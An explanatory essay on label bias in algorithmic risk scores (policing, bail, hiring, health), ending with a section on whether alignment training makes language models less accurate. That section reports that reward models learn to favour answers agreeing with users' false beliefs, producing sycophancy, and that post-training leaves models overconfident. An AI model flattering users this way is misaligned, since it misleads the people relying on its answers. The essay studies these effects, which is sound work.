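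The evidence does not show that police go easier on a black offender than on a white one in the same situation. When the researchers accounted for weapons, injuries, location and other circumstances, the difference for assault nearly disappeared, though white offenders still had about 27 percent higher odds of arrest for robbery. These estimates changed with the mix of cases, and when the victim was black, the link between being white and being arrested was weaker or even reversed. Fogliato and colleagues also describe a study by Lantz and Wenger, which found that when black and white people committed a crime together, police were slightly more likely to arrest the black offenders.

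A risk tool would nevertheless learn from the overall pattern. Suppose 100 released defendants in each Tennessee city go on to commit a simple assault. Police would arrest about 54 of them in Nashville and 26 in Memphis, so a tool trained on both cities would learn to rate Memphis defendants as about half as dangerous as equally dangerous defendants in Nashville. It would tend to underestimate the risk posed by black defendants, and a constraint that lowered their scores further would increase the error.

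### The answer for each offence

| Recorded label | How well it reflects differences in offending between black and white people | Probable effect on true accuracy of a constraint that lowers black defendants' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Drug arrest | Greatly overstates them, at least in Oakland | Raises it |
| Simple assault arrest | Unclear: victims seem to report black offenders more often, but police arrest them less often | Unclear |
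| Robbery or aggravated assault arrest | Roughly right nationally, but arrest rates vary greatly between cities | Lowers it |
| Rape arrest | Roughly right, but police arrest only about a quarter of known offenders of either race | Lowers it |
| Murder arrest | Roughly right | Lowers it |

The last column assumes that the model fits its labels well. For robbery and aggravated assault, two errors seem to offset each other, because victims report a larger share of the incidents with black offenders, but police make arrests in a smaller share of those reported. So there is little reason to think that racial bias in arrests accounts for the estimated downside of fairness constraints in Broward County, since that estimate used re-arrest for violent crime.

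Many tools predict an arrest of any kind, which combines labels of very different quality. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups leave jail. In each group, police arrest 50 people for violence, and another 200 people use drugs. If police arrest 10 percent of the drug users in one group and 30 percent in the other, the recorded re-arrest rates are 7 percent and 11 percent, although the groups behave identically. A developer who predicts only arrests for violence finds no difference between the groups and doesn't need a constraint.

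A tool trained on a narrower label can still misjudge risk. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a tool trained on arrests for all violent crimes may rate sex offenders as safer than they are, because arrests for rape are rare. They suggest either correcting for this or building a separate tool for the type of crime in question.

### Why more information can make a score worse

Corbett-Davies and Goel's remedy for feature bias is to add information to the model, for example adding neighbourhood when arrests depend on it. This remedy requires accurate labels. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when the label is also an arrest, the added information can make predictions of offending worse.

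Take two men who each have two past arrests. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where one offence in five leads to an arrest, and the other lives where only one in ten does. Their records therefore suggest about 10 past offences for the first man and 20 for the other. Suppose the average in both neighbourhoods is 6, and that people tend to move halfway back toward the average:

| | Heavily policed neighbourhood | Lightly policed neighbourhood |
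|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Likely past offences | 10 | 20 |
| Expected future offences | 8 | 13 |
| Expected future arrests | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The man in the heavily policed neighbourhood will probably commit fewer offences, but police will probably arrest him more often. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will give him the higher score, though he should have the lower one. A model that uses only past arrests will give both men the same score. Equal scores are also wrong, but they are closer to the truth. A test on future arrests would still favour the model that includes neighbourhood.

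Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for when to leave a feature out. Let Y be the target, and let s be the amount by which adding the feature raises or lowers a person's score. A rearranged version of their theorem says that adding it changes the mean squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions are from the truth, by

average of s² − 2 × average of (s × Y).

The s² term always increases the error, so the feature helps only if the changes in score follow the target closely enough to make up for it. If the feature adds no information about offending beyond what the other features provide, the second term is zero and the error rises. The error rises even more if, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature is associated with more arrests but less offending. Adding features generally helps if the label's errors are random noise unrelated to the features,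 and the usual advice to include everything rests on this assumption.

The researchers applied this to 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. One model predicted re-arrest from age and number of past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They had no data on actual offending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The simpler model predicted offending better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record. The model that included the district predicted it better if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. The researchers couldn't determine which is true of the county, and neither could a developer with only arrest data.

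With health records, they could check the result against a better label. They trained two models to predict medical cost, using a synthetic version of patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the program, and it also enrolled more black patients, all without a constraint.

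### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

Bail records also have selective labels, since nobody sees what detained defendants would have done. Judges try to detain the riskiest people, so a model trained on released defendants will tend to underestimate risk.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimate the missing outcomes in a series of studies. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021) uses 595,186 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. Cases in the same court at the same time were assigned almost at random among the city's 268 bail judges, some of whom released many more people than others. The outcome was pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime.

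If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the true rate for all defendants, because the defendants are a random selection. No such judge exists, but the researchers could estimate the rate from the judges who come closest. Suppose 24 percent of defendants commit misconduct when a judge releases 60 percent of them, and 29 percent do when a judge releases 80 percent. A straight line through these points reaches 34 percent for a judge who releases everyone. The researchers fitted a separate, more flexible curve for each race. Some judges released 85 percent or more, so the curves did not extend far beyond the data.

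| New York City | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released before trial | 76% | 69% |
| Misconduct among those released | 27% | 34% |
| Estimated misconduct if judges released everyone | 35% | 44% |

These figures imply that about 60 percent of the detained white defendants and 65 percent of the detained black defendants would have committed misconduct. Judges were therefore detaining riskier people on the whole. However, in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), the same researchers attribute two-thirds of the difference in release rates to judges releasing black defendants less often than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

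Algorithms produced a similar disparity. In the 2021 study, a model that did not use race was trained on released defendants and set to recommend releasing as many people as judges did. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, it recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants. Analyzing only released defendants would have put this gap 1.2 points lower, so the missing outcomes had little effect on measured unfairness in New York.

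*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) started with a simple model of the kind many courts use, with 12 inputs such as past convictions and the current charge. Its scores were 2.5 points higher for black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Its mean squared error was 0.24, about what a court would get by giving every defendant the true average risk. Training the model on estimates for all defendants, instead of only on released defendants, reduced the error by about 12.5 percent but hardly changed the racial gap.

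To remove the gap, they estimated how much each input differed on average between black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. For example, black defendants were more likely to have a past felony conviction. They subtracted each difference from black defendants' values and retrained the model on the adjusted inputs. The gap disappeared, and the error was 12.1 percent lower than in the original model.

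Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", which is true compared with the original model. But the gain in accuracy came from estimating the missing outcomes, and the fairness adjustment slightly reduced it. A court that cared only about accuracy would correct for the missing outcomes and skip the fairness adjustment, though skipping it would improve accuracy very little. The adjusted scores also can't be calibrated for both groups, because the groups' estimated misconduct rates differ and the predictions are imperfect.

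This method fills in missing labels but doesn't correct wrong ones. If police are quicker to arrest black defendants for drugs, the estimate of how many would be arrested after release will include that bias. The researchers obtained similar results when they predicted only missed court dates, which the court itself records, so biased arrests probably don't explain the findings.

### When biased selection favours the group treated worse

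Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on the decisions of a prejudiced official can favor the group the official is prejudiced against, although people often assume it will inherit the prejudice. They consider police who search pedestrians for contraband, such as drugs or weapons. The records show what an officer found in each search, but not what the people who weren't searched were carrying.

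Suppose officers stop 100 black and 100 white pedestrians who look identical in the data. In each group, 50 seem nervous and have a 30 percent chance of carrying contraband, while 50 seem calm and have a 10 percent chance. Officers can see who is nervous, but they don't record it. They search only the nervous white pedestrians and find contraband on 15 of 50, or 30 percent. Out of prejudice, they search all 100 black pedestrians and find it on 20, or 20 percent. A model trained on the searches will rate white pedestrians as more likely to carry contraband, although the true rate is 20 percent in both groups. The model's estimate for black pedestrians falls as the officers' prejudice increases.

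Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". It requires that outcomes exist only for people the official selected, that the official holds one group to a different standard, and that the official can see something relevant that is missing from the data. It also depends on the label. If the developer counts everyone who wasn't searched as carrying nothing, the model will estimate 20 percent for black pedestrians and 15 percent for white ones, reproducing the officers' prejudice. The model will also reproduce that prejudice if the developer trains it to predict whom officers search. In arrest records, people the police didn't catch likewise count as having done nothing, which is why the Oakland model reproduced the pattern of policing instead of reversing it.

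The researchers illustrated the result with New York's stop-and-frisk records, which cover more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They hid some searches from the model to imitate different degrees of prejudice, raising the share of searches that involved black pedestrians from 80 to 95 percent. As the share rose, a model trained on the results of the remaining searches put fewer black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels put more black people there.

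The theory assumes that officers honestly record what they find, and that their prejudice lowers their threshold for searching black people. The result could be different if they instead judge one group less accurately. It could also change if the model can't use race, because the bias in one group's records then affects the estimates for both.

A prejudiced bail judge creates fewer records, rather than more, for the group treated worse. Rambachan and Roth use the example of hiring to show that the reversal still occurs in such cases. Like the loan officer who lent only to applicants with steady jobs, a judge who releases only the safest black defendants makes the whole group look safer than it is, and lowering its scores would add to the error. The New York figures fit this pattern, though a real difference in risk could also produce it. Among released defendants, the misconduct rate was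 7 points higher for black defendants than for white ones, while the estimated difference among all defendants was 9 points.

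## How can one tell a correction from a distortion?

In the hiring example, the same 2,000 records fit managers who misjudged 300 qualified people and managers who made no mistakes. The problem is a general one. Among people in Group B with features x, let q(x) be the share with positive recorded labels, h(x) the share who are truly positive, and ν(x) the share of true positives whom the records list as negative. If no true negative has a positive label, then

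q(x) = h(x) × [1 − ν(x)].

The developer sees only the recorded rate q, not the true rate h. If q is 40 percent, h could be 40 percent with no errors, 80 percent with half of the true positives mislabelled, or 100 percent with 60 percent of them mislabelled. Statisticians therefore say that h is not identifiable from the records. Assumptions about the errors can narrow the range. *How to be fair?* proves that if errors depend only on the true label and the group, each group's recorded probabilities are a linear function of the true ones, so a developer who knows the group's error rates can recover every true probability. If errors can also depend on the features, Group B's true rate could be anything from the recorded rate up to 100 percent.

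A biased model doesn't prove that its labels were biased. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues study "introduced unfairness", which a model adds to whatever unfairness its training data contain. Amazon's internal hiring algorithm, for example, reportedly penalized résumés that contained the word "women's", and the usual explanation is that past hiring decisions were biased. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) suggest in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that the model may instead have used such words as a stand-in for something relevant to the job that differed between men and women but was missing from the data. Correcting the labels would help in the first case and add errors in the second. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) treats label bias as a causal question of whether a person's group changed the label in a way that the truth doesn't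 justify.

### Information from outside the records

A second measurement of the target can help tell a correction from a distortion. Mhasawade and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out what one can prove with it. They consider labels that come before the target and labels that come after it. For example, an employer might use training course results as a label for later job performance. That label is unbiased if people with the same result go on to perform equally well, whatever their group.

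If an unbiased measurement shows a difference in the target between groups with the same score, the score doesn't mean the same thing for both groups. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy measure can hide one. Mhasawade and colleagues tested this on the synthetic patient records released by Obermeyer's team, treating cost as biased and the number of chronic conditions as unbiased. In a model without race, white patients cost more than black patients with the same score. Adding race roughly closed the gap in cost but widened the gap in illness, so a developer with only the cost data would have mistaken this change for a correction. The method needs at least one measure known to be unbiased, and the researchers leave open how to detect a biased label without one.

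*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) adapts signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to find bias in human labels when the truth is available for comparison. The theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say "yes". Suppose managers approve 90 percent of qualified and 10 percent of unqualified people in Group A. If they approve 70 and 2 percent in Group B, they distinguish the two kinds about equally well but hold Group B to a stricter standard. If they approve 70 and 30 percent, they are judging Group B less accurately. When half of each group is qualified, this last pattern gives both groups a 50 percent approval rate, so a check for demographic parity would not detect the lower accuracy.

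A random audit, like the work trial for 50 people with low ratings, can provide the truth for a small sample. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend this when measuring everyone would cost too much. Even a sample too small to train a model can show which features improve predictions of the target. The audit has to cover both groups and both labels, since finding that 30 percent of Group B's low ratings are wrong doesn't show bias if the same is true of Group A. Its results generalize only if the people who agree to take part resemble those who don't. Audit studies with fictitious résumés avoid that problem but measure only employers' decisions.

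Quasi-random decisions, such as assigning cases to lenient or strict judges, help only with missing outcomes, and only if the assignment was close to random.

Sometimes the developer knows how the recording process fails. If a test misses 20 percent of cases in Group A and 40 percent in Group B, recorded disease rates of 8 and 6 percent both imply a true rate of 10 percent. This calculation assumes that error rates measured elsewhere apply to these patients. *Fairness On The Ground* warns that more elaborate corrections, which try to remove the causal paths that bias the label, are very sensitive to the assumed causal model, which data usually can't verify.

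### How much error would change the answer?

Without outside information, a developer can still ask how wrong the labels would have to be to change a conclusion. In the hiring example, the break-even point for accuracy is when one sixth of the low ratings are mistaken. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, use a sensitivity analysis to do the same for measures of fairness. They assume a certain amount of label error, calculate every result consistent with it, and raise the amount until the original finding could be false.

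They applied it to COMPAS, assuming that everyone who was arrested again had reoffended. The only errors are then "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without being caught. To keep the algebra simple, they treat black defendants' labels as correct and let α be the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists. If N is the share of white defendants with no re-arrest and F is the share with no re-arrest but a high-risk rating, the true false positive rate lies between

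(F − α) / (N − α) and F / (N − α).

Of every 100 white defendants, about 61 were not re-arrested, and 14 of those were rated high-risk, so the recorded false positive rate is 23 percent. Suppose 12 of the 61 reoffended without being re-arrested, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. The true false positive rate would be 29 percent if all 12 were rated low-risk and about 4 percent if all 12 were rated high-risk. The rate for black defendants was about twice the recorded white rate, so the gap would remain either way. This contradicts a popular reading of the impossibility proofs, that COMPAS had unequal error rates only because the groups had unequal base rates. Fogliato and colleagues found that the disparities would be larger than the recorded ones for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders.

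The finding that COMPAS was calibrated by race is much less secure. It could fail if 4 percent of white defendants were hidden recidivists with particular scores, and at 7 percent it might fail whatever their scores. In a separate test of each score level, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to overturn the finding if all had a score of eight. With a limit on how many could share a score, 30 were needed. These worst cases were chosen to overturn the finding with as few errors as possible, and they don't show that any such errors exist.

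The researchers also built a risk model from Pennsylvania sentencing records. It appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk, so a developer might want to lower their scores. But if 6.9 percent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the original scores could already be calibrated for reoffending, and lowering them would distort them. This again assumes that white offenders are more likely to escape arrest, which is plausible for drug offences. For robbery and assault, the police reports from 16 states suggest the reverse, so the analysis would have to add the offenders who escaped arrest to the other group.

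In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of analysis and applied it to 14 standard datasets. For an income model trained to satisfy equalized odds, with up to 5 percent of labels wrong and 5 percent of people missing from the data, the true violation could be as large as mathematically possible. Demographic parity was again the most robust measure, but that doesn't make it the right target. Stronger assumptions gave narrower ranges. In COMPAS, for example, assuming that label errors were unrelated to the features let the researchers calculate the true false negative rate exactly. They warn that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security, and advise starting with as few assumptions as possible.

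### Is the model predicting something else?

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test that doesn't require the true target. In psychology, a depression questionnaire lacks discriminant validity if its answers predict anxiety as well as they predict depression. Coston asks whether a model predicts acceptable proxies for its target better than it predicts something it shouldn't track, such as race.

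The test first uses a held-out sample to convert the model's score into a separate probability for each outcome. It then compares each probability with what happened to each person, and checks whether the errors are significantly larger for the forbidden outcome. If they are, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small. Coston then advises getting more data and, if the model still doesn't pass, reconsidering what it should predict.

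Coston tried this on law school records, with a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 46 percent of students, but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent. A version trained to hide race from its internal representation also failed.

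The result for race is probably due in part to the make-up of the data, in which 93 percent of students were white. Someone who knew nothing about individual students could give each a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of above-median grades, and would have a smaller error on race than on grades for 93 percent of them. Converting the scores separately for each outcome doesn't remove this advantage. But a measure of ranking that doesn't depend on base rates supports the same conclusion. The model ranked a white student above a non-white one 89 percent of the time, but ranked a student with above-median first-year grades above one without only 63 percent of the time.

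For COMPAS, Coston compared re-arrest with being under 25 and with being black. The scores failed both tests, though they failed the race test narrowly, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. The age result has the same weakness as the law school result, because fewer than a third of defendants were under 25 and nearly half were arrested again.

The test can give a developer reason to doubt a model, but it can't show that the labels are wrong. The law school model's predictions may correlate with race because test scores do, even if the grades are fair. And as Coston acknowledges, a model can pass the test by predicting re-arrest well, even if re-arrest is a poor measure of crime.

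### Matching the remedy to the fault

Once a developer has evidence of a fault, the remedy depends on what kind of fault it is:

| Fault | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The label measures the wrong thing | Train on a better target | Chronic conditions instead of medical cost |
| Features are noisier for one group | Collect better features | Rent payments for people with thin credit files |
| People are missing from the data | Reweight the recorded cases or estimate the missing outcomes | Defendants whom judges detained |
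| Labels have a known error rate | Correct for it in training | A test that misses more cases in one group |
| Labels favour one group, and the features reveal who belongs to it | Use features that carry less of the bias | A scoring rubric for applications |

The table omits collecting more records of the same kind because doing so doesn't remove label bias. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, by Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, examines the danger of label bias.

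Isley and colleagues tested the last remedy on 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points each, with b between 0 and 2.5.

The usual way to give a computer model an application is to convert the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures its content. Although the researchers left out gender as a feature, a model could identify it from the embeddings almost perfectly. They also rewrote applications to change names, pronouns and other signs of gender, and compared a model's predictions for the male and female versions. If the added bias depends only on gender, this difference should be

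difference with correct labels + 2b × D,

where D is how much the rewriting changes the estimated probability that the applicant is male. For the embeddings, D was 0.91, so the model would learn nearly all of the added bias. With b at 2.5, a program that admitted the top fifth of applicants by predicted score would have admitted almost no women.

The alternative was a rubric of 396 items that admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework, grades and work experience. A language model scored every application on each item. These scores contained little information about gender, and a model trained on them treated the male and female versions almost identically. It also admitted the most women and the applicants with the highest original scores, at every level of bias. The rubric predicted the original scores better than the embeddings did, although it was worse at predicting the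 biased labels.

The rubric works because it includes little information related to the bias. When the researchers instead favoured applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew, because the rubric includes field of study. The rubric also has to include the criteria that matter. The experiment was favourable in this respect because the officers whose scores served as the truth judged applications on much the same criteria.

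Two other remedies over-corrected in the same experiment. One removed every correlation between the embeddings and gender. This pushed admissions toward demographic parity even though the male and female applicants differed in relevant ways, and the admitted class had lower original scores than the class chosen by the rubric. The other averaged the predictions for male and female versions of each applicant. With correct labels, the embedding model had rated male versions about 0.6 points lower than female ones, although the officers' scores showed no significant gender gap among applicants with similar rubric results. The model had probably used gender as a stand-in for qualifications that the embeddings missed, rather than learned a bias against men. Averaging removed that information and penalized qualified women.

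A remedy of the right kind can also go too far. Suppose 50 percent of Group A and 40 percent of Group B are qualified, but the records show 50 and 30 percent, so half of the recorded gap is an error. Raising Group B's approval rate from 30 to 40 percent can correct the error, but raising it to 50 percent requires approving unqualified people. Brown and Dai, in *Label Bias, Label Shift*, note that most research on label bias assumes equal base rates, which would make 50 percent the correct rate for Group B.

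The pattern of label errors matters as well as their number. Brown and Dai trained several debiasing methods on two kinds of data. In the first, qualified people in the disadvantaged group had negative labels. In the second, unqualified people in the other group also had positive labels. Most methods worked adequately on both. The results of one method, which adjusts outputs toward equalized odds while preserving calibration, depended heavily on the pattern and very little on how many labels were wrong.

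### Four conditions for a correction

It is reasonable to call a change to a model a correction if it meets four conditions:

1. The developer names the target, such as illness or repayment of a mortgage, separately from the recorded label.
2. Evidence from outside the training records shows that the labels are wrong and in which direction.
3. The remedy addresses that kind of error.
4. The changed model predicts the target better according to a measurement that is more reliable than the original label.

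Replacing medical cost with a label that included health meets the first three criteria. It largely meets the fourth, though a measure that wasn't part of the new label would be better evidence. Imposing demographic parity on Jiang and Nachum's crime model doesn't meet the second or fourth, because they had no better labels to compare with the recorded ones.

To show that a change that fails these conditions is a distortion, a critic also has to name the target and show that predictions of it became worse. A fall in recorded accuracy shows this only if there is good reason to trust the records.

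### When nobody can measure the target

One objection is that many important targets have no agreed measurement. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of an employer that wants to predict "employee quality" and uses performance reviews, which other research has found to be biased against some groups. No laboratory test can determine who the better employee is. Isley and colleagues point out that people also disagree about what admissions should reward, for example, about how much weight to give leadership experience.

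The conditions still apply to narrower claims. An employer can't prove that a change improves predictions of merit, but it can test whether the change improves predictions of sales, error rates or whether employees stay for two years. Each is an imperfect proxy for merit, so it helps to choose ones unlikely to share the same bias. If the model gets better at predicting managers' ratings but not sales or error rates, it may only have become better at predicting managers' opinions. An audit study can also reveal discrimination without any measure of merit, provided everyone agrees that an applicant's group is not itself a qualification.

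The proxies can also conflict because they measure different outcomes. Suppose one admissions model selects students who get higher grades, and another selects students who more often go into public service. If both outcomes are recorded correctly, neither model corrects the other. The school has to decide what it wants from its students, and it can't settle that by collecting more accurate labels.

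## Does alignment training make language models less accurate?

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT writes text instead of giving people risk scores, but it also learns from labels. Developers train it in two stages. In the first, the label is the next word a person wrote, and in the second, it is usually a rating of the model's answer. False statements can be common in what people write, and people can rate false answers highly, so neither stage guarantees accuracy. Later training would have an accurate model to distort only if ordinary text were a reliable record of the world.

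### Words and ratings as labels

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next word in a large amount of text. Suppose 70 percent of writers follow "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 30 percent with "Sydney". The model that best fits these labels gives Sydney a 30 percent probability. This is a calibrated prediction of what people write, but the chance that Sydney is the capital is zero.

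Pre-training produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and "alignment training" usually means this stage. Developers often begin with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Next, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, give the formula that most reward models use. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

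P(raters prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and one answer politely agrees while another corrects the mistake. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 60 percent of the time, the reward model will learn to score it about 0.4 higher, and reinforcement learning will push the language model toward agreeing, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. The ratings correctly record what raters liked, but they are a biased proxy for truth. Demir and colleagues cite work by Sharma and others, who found that reward models give higher scores to answers that match a user's stated views. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that training on human ratings can make models more sycophantic.

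### How text misstates the world

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often people write about something and how often it happens. Suppose a town has 900 female and 100 male nurses, and a local newspaper mentions each of them once. It specifies the nurse's gender for half of the men, because it seems notable, but for only 1 percent of the women. The phrase "male nurse" then appears 50 times and "female nurse" 9 times. When the newspaper specifies a nurse's gender, a model that fits this text perfectly will predict "male" 85 percent of the time, although every sentence in the text is true. Writers can also cause the opposite error by leaving out people who don't fit a stereotype.

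*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) focuses on age because it has a true value, so online content can be compared with official figures. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, but nearly 1.4 million online images and videos show women as younger. In sales, production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, while Google Images showed the men as older. The comparison is by industry because the census figures don't give age by gender for each occupation.

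Many of these images are individually correct. For the pictures from the film site IMDb, for instance, the researchers used celebrities' real ages, and the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. A model that learns about working women from such pictures has the same problem as a model trained on data with people missing.

The researchers found the same association in nine language models trained on online text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI base model, the more strongly a social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles. In census data, the share of women in an occupation is not correlated with the median age of its workers. The model's associations still helped predict real age patterns, so the text was informative as well as distorted.

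Post-training had not removed the problem from ChatGPT. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues asked its GPT-4o mini version to write about 35,000 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them almost a year less experience. When it scored the résumés out of 100, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men slightly more than women. An extra 20 years added about 0.8 points more to a man's score than to a woman's. The researchers didn't test the same model before post-training, so their results don't show whether post-training reduced or increased the bias.

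### What an answer can be checked against

Whether post-training makes a model less accurate depends on the kind of answer it gives:

| What the model produces | What one can check it against |
|---|---|
| A factual answer | The facts |
| A degree of confidence | How often answers given with that confidence are right |
| A decision about a person | That person's later outcome, or the model's decision about an identical person with a different name |
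| A value judgment | Nothing, until someone chooses the value |
| An invented person or story | Whatever the user wanted |

The last row often causes confusion. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) compared US labour statistics with the fictional workers that four models invented for 41 occupations. If a user wants a typical group of workers, any mismatch with the statistics is an error. But if a novelist asks for one nurse, either a man or a woman would be an acceptable answer.

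### Confidence after post-training

The best evidence that post-training can damage a model comes from calibration. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report is an early source for this finding, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect in newer models. It tested six open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, before and after post-training, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

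For every question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the four answers. They sorted these probabilities into ten bands and compared the average probability in each band with the share of its answers that were correct. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band. For example, if a model is 90 percent confident in 100 answers and 70 of them are right, that band has a difference of 20 points. The "after" columns are for the post-trained model in its usual chat format:

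| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 7 points | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 6 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 4 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 4 points | 14 points |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 6 points | 42 points |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 10 points | 25 points |

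After post-training, all six models answered more questions correctly but were worse at estimating how likely they were to be right. The mean squared error of their probabilities, a standard measure of accuracy that penalizes misplaced confidence as well as wrong answers, rose from 0.15 to 0.23 on average. A student who only wants the answer is better off with the post-trained model. A doctor who orders a test whenever the model's confidence is below 90 percent may be worse off, because its confidence will reach 90 percent too often.

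Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues traced most of the damage to the training and a smaller part to the chat format. They also found that a model is more confident in an answer when it appears as the model's own than when the same words appear as the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked for the model's confidence. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it made the model less overconfident without retraining.

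One cause seems to be the way developers score answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes an argument by Kalai and others that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that is 30 percent sure of an answer can expect 0.3 marks for guessing and none for "I don't know". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite evidence that reward models give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct.

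Biased human raters can't fully explain why training makes models more overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) studied reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The labels record correctness directly, yet the training still made models more overconfident. The models were badly overconfident on these problems even before the training, with calibration errors above 30 points, so an earlier version of a model isn't always well calibrated.

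Further training can also reverse the loss of calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3 models whose training had ended with reinforcement learning and trained them further on example answers, some of which were the models' own correct solutions. Their average calibration error afterwards was 3.4 points, compared with 13.5 points for models that received more reinforcement learning instead. Loss of calibration therefore results from particular training methods, and a developer can correct it by measuring calibration and training to improve it.

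### Facts about groups

In 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) opens with this case. The pictures were wrong because a historical picture should match the historical facts. A request for a picture of "a doctor" has no single right answer, and a varied set of doctors may resemble the real profession more closely than the pictures most common online. The Gemini case shows that a push for diversity can override facts. It is weaker evidence about alignment training, because we can't tell from the pictures whether the error came from training or from something else, such as instructions the system added to users' requests.

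Wang and colleagues argue that fairness tests encourage such mistakes. Of 37 earlier tests for language models, they found 32 on which a model could do well by never distinguishing between groups. They built eight benchmarks on which it can't. Four ask about facts and four about values:

| Benchmark | What it asks | Basis for the "right" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Religion (fact) | Which of two countries has a larger share of a religious group? | Pew Research Center figures |
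| Occupation (fact) | Which group is overrepresented in a job? | US labour statistics |
| Law (fact) | When does US law allow or require different treatment? | 66 situations based on case law |
| Asylum (fact) | Which religious group has a stronger claim to asylum from a country? | Data on discrimination by governments |
| Assumptions (value) | Which of two assumptions about people is more harmful? | Assumptions that fit a stereotype do more harm |
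| Offensive remarks (value) | Which of two remarks is more harmful? | Remarks about marginalized groups do more harm |
| Affirmative action (value) | Should a profession try to recruit more people from a group? | Yes, if the job pays well and the group is underrepresented |
| Cultural appropriation (value) | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest? | People outside a culture shouldn't profit from its symbols at its members' expense |

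Each benchmark has 1,000 questions on which the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 on which it treats them alike. Let A be the number of questions of the first kind on which the model picks the correct group, and let W be the number of questions of the second kind on which it wrongly picks either group. The researchers calculate

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

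A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that always distinguishes between groups, and picks the correct group whenever there is one, scores 1 for difference awareness but 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores about one third on both.

The researchers tested ten post-trained models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored almost perfectly on two popular older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Models with better general knowledge did better on contextual awareness but no better on difference awareness.

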